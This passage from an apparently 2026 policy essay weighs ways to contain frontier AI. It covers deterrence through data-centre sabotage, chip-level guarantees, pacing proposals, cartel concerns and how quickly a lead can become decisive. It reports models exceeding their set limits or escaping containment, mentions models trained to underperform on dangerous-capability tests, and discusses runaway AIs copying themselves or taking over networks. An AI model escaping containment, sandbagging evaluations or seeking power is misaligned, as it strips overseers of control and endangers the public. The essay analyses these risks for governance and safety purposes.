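- Tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- Watch the run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond its instructions.

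AISI also adopted tighter network controls and live monitoring, and concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

Most of these changes address carelessness, and they should make another open connection much less likely. They will help less against a model that finds a flaw nobody knew about, as OpenAI's did. Several layers are safer than one. If three layers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But a model clever enough to get past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next, so the real failure rate is higher. In a later post, Anthropic said that it is still hard to identify the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

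### The weakest developer

Suppose each of six developers has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious failure, such as losing control of a dangerous model. A single company might consider that risk acceptable. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six get through the year is 0.95 to the power of 6, or about 74 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 26 percent. Over five years, that chance rises to about 79 percent.

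| Developers | Yearly chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| Six with a 5% risk each | 26% |
| Twelve with a 5% risk each | 46% |
| Five with a 1% risk and one with 5% | 10% |
| Five with a 1% risk and one with 20% | 24% |

One careless developer can account for most of the total risk, even when the other five are careful. In the last row, if the five careful companies reduced their risk to zero, the total would fall only from 24 to 20 percent. Doubling the number of developers also raises the total risk greatly. This conflicts directly with the balance-of-power approach, whose supporters want many independent developers because each may provide another defender.

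Real failures are probably not independent. Developers use similar training methods and sometimes the same outside testers, and Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of a year without any is higher than 74 percent, but several may happen at once, leaving fewer unaffected developers to help.

A containment failure need not lead to a takeover. If people outside caught and shut down nine escaped AIs in ten, each developer's yearly chance of an uncaught escape would fall to 0.5 percent, and the chance of at least one such escape among six developers would be about 3 percent. But the escaped AIs most capable of taking power would presumably also be the hardest to catch.

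### Threatening a rival's data centres

A careful company cannot make its competitors careful, and a government cannot simply order foreign companies to be careful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states use threats to make AI development in other countries more careful. They stress that one loss of control anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so every state has a reason to care how its rivals build AI.

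Their strategy has three parts. The best known is deterrence. If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, they sabotage its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope that states will expect sabotage and so never try. If one did, the other states would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and in the extreme case to wider hostilities. Starting with the milder steps gives the targeted state chances to back down.

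Nonproliferation, the second part, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would license advanced chips and track where they go, much as they account for nuclear material, and developers would protect their model weights. The last part, competitiveness, includes making chips at home and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, so that a state does not become weak while restraining others.

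"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its proposal a multipolar strategy because it would leave several powers able to stop one another. The paper rejects a US attempt to build superintelligence first and keep a monopoly, since China would probably act to prevent it. It is also skeptical of a voluntary moratorium and of letting everybody develop and distribute AI without restrictions. MAIM combines containment with a balance of power. A state that is behind in AI could stop the leader by breaking its machines, even without an AI good enough to defeat the leader's. This resembles Wu's argument that technology for blocking others is easier to build than technology for dominating them.

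Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people involved. During one, a state could gain a huge lead, and its developers would be most likely to lose control. The same threat might therefore prevent takeover by either a state or an AI. But it has to work early, because bombing the data centre where a runaway AI began would achieve little once the AI had copied itself onto computers around the world.

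### Whether the threats would work

**Detecting a bid.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, agrees that states will try to stop a rival from building it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence needs a line that other states can tell has been crossed, and that fully automated research is a poor choice of line. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time outsiders are sure, it may be too late to respond. The partial automation that METR found at Anthropic fits this worry, and METR had access that no foreign government would get.

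Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, and security at most laboratories is lax enough for foreign spies to learn a lot. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. These arguments are reasonable on whether a state would notice a very large AI project, but less convincing on whether it could tell what the chips inside were doing.

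Threats are also supposed to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and move to inspections later.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can return to the last good one. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued to build AI, but more slowly.

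Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expected sabotage would have to divert money from research to protecting its computers, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Delay is useful if people use the time to make AI safer, but if sabotage slows both sides equally, the leader stays ahead.

This part of the strategy also conflicts with good security at the developer. MAIM relies on data centres remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But poor security could let a thief steal the weights or an AI escape. Some protections, such as guarding the weights closely while leaving the building easy to bomb, would avoid the conflict, but a network that keeps hackers from stealing a model also makes it harder for them to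 damage it.

**Escalation.** Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. MIRI thinks the other side would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which could lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. An agreed ladder of small steps, with regular talks, would at least make it more predictable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a race also raises the risk of war, but expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Eventual escalation seems plausible unless the rivals reduce their threats to each other. The paper also warns that states under a deterrence regime might want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power.

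Patell and Guest note that experts disagree enormously about how likely states are to attack a rival's AI programme. They put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and researchers at RAND, an American think tank, at the low end. If RAND's researchers are right, war is less likely, but the threat of attack that is supposed to deter states is also less believable.

**Misjudgement.** A state might attack a harmless project. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 percent of real bids but also 10 percent of harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have warned about premature attacks based on such intelligence. States could also fail to stop a real bid. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably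 won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to act against a rival in time. They also question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies already take AI seriously enough, and that full automation of research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. They concede that poor information makes mistaken attacks more likely, but say this is true with or without MAIM. Their best remedy is more openness about what each side is building. Starting with mild measures would also help, because a state can apologise more easily for wrongly disrupting a project than for wrongly bombing it.

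MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Other states could observe these activities more easily and would have years instead of weeks to respond. But this would mean giving up or delaying many useful AI systems.

### What chips could prove

States might need fewer spies and threats if AI chips could provide evidence of how they are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that checks its use. All data entering and leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could then sign a statement about the chip's work with a secret key. Other states could verify the signature. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key, and it could also destroy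 the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

The processors could combine their records before reporting. A state could thus prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues describe several other claims that states could verify:

- The approximate location of a chip, which would help to detect smuggling.
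- The total compute used in training, including a claim that no model trained on a given set of chips had exceeded a limit.
- A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, without giving the testers the model.
- The training methods used, if some turn out to be safer than others.
- Where a model can run and with which safeguards.

The chips could also enforce limits. A training run above a certain size might need a licence that expires, or approval from several states. Threats deter only those who fear the consequences, and Petrie and colleagues point out that terrorists may not. A runaway AI may not either, but it still couldn't train a successor on chips that blocked unauthorised runs.

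The same technology could help maintain a balance of power. A leading developer could send its encrypted model to chips in another country, whose government could then use it privately. The government could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it away. This would answer the objection that millions of customers of one company are no counterweight to it, at least until the company built a better model and kept it for itself.

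None of this was ready when Petrie and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules. The cases would have to resist tampering by governments, and each side would have to trust the factories that made them. Older chips without the new hardware would also remain in use. Proving that a model is safe is considerably harder than proving how much compute someone used, partly because a developer might train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

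### Who would enforce the limits

Containing dangerous AI everywhere would require an authority that can locate the chips, inspect what they are being used for and stop anyone who refuses to cooperate, including powerful governments. Such an authority might itself be the concentration of power that containment is supposed to prevent. If it could switch off everyone else's AI while running its own, it would be well on the way to becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A misaligned AI that captured the enforcement system could use it to shut down rivals without fighting them.

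The authority could promise to use its powers only against dangerous AI, but others would have reason to doubt that promise. Patell and Guest describe two problems with American promises of restraint. A state that would suffer for breaking a promise today may suffer little for breaking it once it is vastly more powerful. Governments also change, and leaders who sincerely want to show restraint now may want something else when domination is within reach. Both problems would apply to an authority that ran the world's chip controls for decades.

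One answer is to divide the authority. Petrie and colleagues would allow a quorum of states to set the rules for the chips. If any change needed four votes out of five, no single state could impose a rule, but any two could block one. Blocking a rule may be dangerous in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so. If each update needed four votes, two states could shut down every chip by refusing to approve the next one. The designers could reduce this danger by permanently allowing some kinds of work, but a runaway AI could use those permissions too, so they would have to be narrow.

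MAIM needs no world government or other central authority because the states police one another. But it relies on threats, which risk escalation and misjudgement, and it mainly protects states strong enough to make them. Hendrycks and colleagues address the related charge that chip controls concentrate power, which depends partly on how few companies make chips.

The less compute a dangerous AI requires, the more intrusive an enforcer has to be. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a limited number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. As algorithms improve, they would have to watch smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps machines that ordinary businesses own. Containment is therefore most attractive for the next few years, while the strongest AI still needs so much hardware. A plan to continue containment indefinitely would need a much better answer to the question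 of who controls the inspectors.

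## The case for slowed release and slower development

Containment gets harder as AI becomes more capable and needs fewer chips, so people who favour it often also want more time. An AI company can give them time by slowing either the release of its models or their development, and people call either one a slowdown or a pause.

Suppose a company could finish a new model in January. Under slowed release, it finishes the model then but withholds it from the public until July. This keeps the model away from criminals while banks and software makers repair their systems, but the company can still use it to build the next model, and its executives might use it to seize power. Under pacing, the company builds more slowly and finishes in July, so nobody, including the company, has the model before then. This also limits what the company can do, but everyone waits longer for new medicines and other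 benefits.

A company can also delay its own staff's use of a finished model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between delaying release to customers, use inside the company, and further training, and favours delaying internal use. A developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each new version, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Training could continue in the meantime, because developers that had to stop training for every test would submit fewer versions. This rule is a form of pacing because it keeps staff from using the new model to speed up work on its successor during the delay.

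### The early case against sharing everything

In 2015 no company had a model dangerous enough to withhold, and the argument was about publishing research. Alexander's post for Slate Star Codex opens with an imaginary history in which wealthy people in the 1920s fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts, and they send instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly. But a small mistake in building the bomb makes it powerful enough to destroy half the planet. Within a week, people in both hemispheres make that mistake and the whole planet is destroyed.

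Alexander calls the careful developer Dr. Good and the careless one Dr. Amoral. Dr. Amoral skips the testing, so he wins any race in which the two are otherwise equal. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage, but publishing their work lets Dr. Amoral use it too.

The argument is strongest if there is a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability within weeks or months. Sharing would then bring little benefit, because people would hardly have time to use their own AIs before a superhuman one appeared. Dr. Good would also need a long time for testing, since an AI as clever as a cow may reveal little about how its superhuman successor will behave. But secrecy gives him time only until Dr. Amoral finds the same methods, which may not take long now that the leading American companies are months apart.

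Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders, and co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted much of it in a 2016 email that OpenAI later published (excerpted in Willison, 2024). Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. Everyone should benefit from the AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought OpenAI should share everything in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because doing so helped recruitment.

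Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes the trade-off in more general terms. He thought sharing is mostly helpful in the short run, because more people can use and improve the technology. Close to superintelligence, sharing may make the race too tight for anyone to be careful. For example, a leader that is eight months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be in front. If published research has cut its lead to one month, the same testing would leave it five months behind. Bostrom also recognised that sharing makes a monopoly less likely, and he saw far fewer drawbacks in sharing safety techniques. His argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

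### What companies held back in 2026

By 2026 companies had models that they considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. Both companies wanted to give defenders a head start over attackers.

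OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters. Withholding such a model from customers is sensible but solves only part of the problem, because it can also exceed its limits on OpenAI's own computers. Customers waited only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

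Both companies also slowed development of new models. OpenAI had already paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, in September the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

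Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also delayed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that releases will resume when Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

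### How withholding can widen the gap

A company that withholds its models keeps the best AI for itself, which can work against the goal of stopping anyone from getting too far ahead. How far ahead the company gets depends on how long it delays release and how quickly its rivals progress.

Suppose that all companies improve at the same steady rate. The leader releases each model d months after finishing it. Its nearest rival is l months behind and releases each model r months after finishing it. The leader's latest release is then d months behind its best internal model, and the rival's latest release is l + r months behind that model. The public will use whichever release is better, so it will be behind the leader's internal model by the smaller of d and l + r months.

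| Situation | Leader's delay (d) | Rival's lag (l) | Rival's delay (r) | Public's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release quickly | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Only the leader withholds | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Both withhold | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| The leader withholds and the rival is far behind | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month | 6 months |

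If only the leader withholds its model, the gap is limited to three months, because the rival then releases an equally capable one. From that point, the leader's delay no longer protects anyone from misuse. If the rival agrees to wait six months as well, the delay protects people for the whole period, but the gap doubles. An agreement that looks responsible would therefore give two companies six months of exclusive access to the AI.

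Restricted release narrows the gap for some people. If the leader lets a software maker use a model after one month, the software maker is only one month behind. But the leader chooses who gets access and can take it away.

Pacing does not widen the gap in this way. If all the companies start and finish each model later but keep the same release delays, the public stays the same number of months behind and the difference in ability shrinks. If models gain 12 points a year on some test, a six-month gap is worth 6 points; at half that speed, it is worth 3. If the leader alone stops building for two months, the rival catches up and l falls to zero. In the second row of the table, the public's gap would then fall from three months to one. This helps the balance of power, though it may be bad for safety if the leader was the more careful company.

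The measures Anthropic announced in November partly work against each other. The company has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models. If it kept such a model from the public for three months, it could still use the model for that research for about two and a half months while the public had nothing as good, unless a rival released a comparable model.

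### The campaign to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that people would have the option later, but they did not ask for an immediate one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

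Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers could now use the extra time well. Amodei estimated that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

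He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

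According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants companies to spend the time on better operations (such as monitoring and sandboxes), alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. He also favours checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain level of ability can advance only if there is evidence that it has specific safety properties.

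The first step is the furthest along. Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment in October, and OpenAI made the same commitment to embedded evaluators. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the companies had not given evaluators all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

On the second step, six companies have signed an accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the dates they agreed on 3 December. By the end of 2026, they are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January, they are to aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these measures limits how fast a company can build AI. The third step has barely begun, although the United States and China have agreed on a hotline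 for AI incidents.

### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. He now wanted a law because he did not think the public should rely on companies to regulate themselves. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Every leading company would have embedded evaluators.

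The last two parts deal with speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its next models, although it could use the model for safety work immediately. Regulators would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers limits on ability to a limit on compute, but he has not proposed specific levels.

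On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued that even an AI with perfectly human values could escape control if its intelligence went too far beyond what people could understand. They therefore wanted society to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and to raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They would rely on an agreement among companies rather than on the law, as Amodei would.

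Both essays followed a proposal Pachocki made on 22 November, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki would base limits on AI development partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each word that came next, average −ln p over the text, and raise e to the power of that average. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies might agree not to build a model with a perplexity below a certain number until researchers could monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

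### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei's waiting period would probably not provide the year or two he hopes for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days.

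The effect is small because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of the 72 it could have done with the new model. Once it can use the new model, it can do the missing 12 days' worth in ten days. The wait would delay research more if each model were a much larger improvement on the last.

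The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the original proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei gave the numbers, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumed for illustration that AI might need six more generations once it started to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days, even if each one stopped all research.

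AI Futures has suggested a much longer wait, under which only AIs that finished training at least nine months ago could take part in AI research. Another of the group's plans limits how much compute companies use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies report how they use their chips and an independent auditor check the reports. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent.

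Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year. They do not expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate a more lasting agreement. These estimates depend on how much AI will speed up its own development, which is very uncertain, but they support the view that short waits matter much less than large cuts in research compute.

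In June, Amadori made a more basic objection to an earlier Amodei essay. He argued that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI, because restricting its deployment will not prevent a catastrophe. The November proposals partly address his objection because they cover training and internal use, but they would still allow companies to work towards superintelligence.

### Would the leaders gain a cartel?

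If competing companies agree to build less, they may be forming a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this complaint about Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and then keep others out. He also pointed out that Amodei wants to give officials the power to shut AI down but doesn't explain who would control those officials.

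Such agreements already carry legal risk in the United States. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of prosecution may deter companies even from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. A joint pause is riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but automatically condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons. A pause in building and releasing AI looks very much like such an agreement.

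Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any deal. Still, a company's lawyers may not want to spend years finding out, especially since a company that loses may have to pay three times the damage.

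The risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The scheme has several versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to stop. This carries little legal risk, but companies may not trust each other to do it.
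- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells companies when to pause. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's work.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with each other. This is the most likely to hold and also the most likely to be illegal.

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove a cartel. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop when their models reach certain abilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies. Amodei also wants any exemption limited to cooperation on safety.

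A law would remove the legal problem, but the leading companies might still profit, because they could save a lot of money if none of them had to keep spending to match the others. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which helps beginners, but the rules would start to apply just as a newcomer became a serious competitor. But an ordinary cartel sells less in order to charge more, while Larsen and Dean's plan would give customers more computing power. A limit on AI capability would also hold back the leaders first and let others catch up. The cartel objection therefore seems strongest against joint delays in release, which leave the companies with AI that nobody else has, and weakest against limits on capability.

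Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws and let people sue companies for harm. This would give more authorities power over AI companies, but it would not stop an official from blocking a company's training because the company belongs to a political opponent.

### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors. Google has not slowed its releases. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

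An American law could make Google wait as well, but it could not bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If China did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. He would protect the lead by restricting chip exports and China's remote use of foreign data centres.

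Slower American progress might also slow China down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, note that Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, and may also steal models and research. If American companies had less advanced models, there would be less to copy. This argument is good as long as Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, but it weakens as they get closer to the frontier. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the United States has ways to manage the risk.

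These replies make a good case for a delay of several months. They don't justify slowing down alone for one or two years, because Amodei himself estimates that the lead is shorter than that. For a slowdown that long, he would need either export controls that slow China a great deal or an agreement that China also keeps. His third step is therefore essential to the plan, though it is the furthest from completion.

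### Checking who complies

Slowed release is easy to check because anyone can see whether a company is selling a model. It is much harder to tell whether a company is secretly training one or using a finished model for research it has promised to postpone.

Auditors could count a company's chips and compare their activity with its reports, as Larsen and Dean propose. These checks should reveal a very large secret training run more easily than a small one. The hashes in annawang's scheme would show which version of a model a company had registered and when, but not whether its researchers had used it too early. To check that, evaluators would also need records from inside the company.

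Written assessments are easier to manipulate. Zvi worries that a company could satisfy the wording of a law without taking the risks seriously. He notes that Anthropic already wrote a separate safety framework to comply with a California law, in addition to the one it uses itself.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because models divide text into different pieces and companies may test them on different texts. Diario TI reported that Pachocki acknowledged this difficulty, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot confirm them. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

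Inspectors can deter some companies without catching every violation immediately. If they have a 30 percent chance of discovering a secret project in any three months, they have about a 76 percent chance of discovering it within a year. But if the project needs only three months to produce an AI that no one else can stop, they have only a 30 percent chance of discovering it in time.

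## Can one AI pull far enough ahead of the rest?

Whether inspectors have enough time depends on how quickly a small lead can become a commanding one. Companies usually describe their leads in months, but a rival that may have to fight the leading AI needs to know how much stronger that AI is. The same lead in months can mean a small or large gap in strength, depending on the pattern of growth.

### What a four-month lead is worth

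Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, four months later. Capability here means a quantity that can double, such as how much research a company's AIs do in a day.

If capability doubles at a steady pace, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower if the doubling time is four months, and 16 times as capable if it is one month. These ratios stay the same over time as long as the lead stays at four months.

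Under diminishing returns, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's shrinks towards 1. For example, if capability grows in proportion to the time spent on research, a leader with a four-month head start is 1.5 times as capable as the follower after 12 months of work (12 to 8), but only 1.09 times as capable after four years (48 to 44).

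Growth can also accelerate if better AI speeds up research so much that each doubling takes less time than the last. In a simple formula for this, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date at which the formula gives infinity. Capability can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before T, but it describes the growth leading up to that point. A follower four months behind has capability proportional to 1/(T − t + 4), with time in months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of (T − t + 4)/(T − t).

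The table compares the three patterns for a leader that began work 24 months before T.

| Time left before T | Diminishing returns | Doubling every four months | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 months | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.21 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 week | 1.2 | 2 | 18 |

A year before T, the accelerating leader has the smallest advantage of the three, so a narrow gap between today's companies is weak evidence that it will stay narrow.

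### When a coalition runs out of time

In the earlier coalition arithmetic, a leader with 30 percent of the world's resources loses if all the others unite against it. Now suppose the leader's resources double every four months and the others' double every six. After t months, the leader has 30 × 2^(t/4) and the others have 70 × 2^(t/6). The two are equal after about 15 months, and from then on the leader can beat all the others combined.

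That deadline depends heavily on the assumptions. If the others double every five months, they have about two years. If they lose a third of their strength to poor coordination, they have less than eight months. If they grow as fast as the leader, the leader stays at 30 percent no matter how fast they all grow. Under steady doubling, a leader therefore has to grow faster than its rivals to pull ahead, for example by buying more chips or keeping its discoveries secret.

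Accelerating growth removes this requirement. If three rivals each stay exactly four months behind the leader, the leader has 31 percent of the total capability of all four a year before T, 50 percent two months before T, and 62.5 percent one month before T. The rivals lose their ability to stop the leader even though the lag never grows.

### How long leads last now

Recent AI models have held the lead only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on more than 50 tests into its Capabilities Index. In July 2026 Epoch AI counted 17 models that had led the index since February 2024, for a median of about seven weeks each. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has led for even 100.

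This count exaggerates how often the lead passes from one company to another, because it includes companies overtaking their own models and differences within the margin of error. Epoch AI's scores for individual models give a better idea of the gaps between companies. For each of five companies, the table compares the highest-scoring model it released in the first half of 2026 with an earlier model from another company that had already scored at least as high.

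| Company | Model and score | Earlier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 | GPT-5 | at least 8 months |

OpenAI had the top score, with Anthropic and Google close behind. Other possible members of a coalition were four to eight months behind. The table covers only public models, so it would not show a much better private one.

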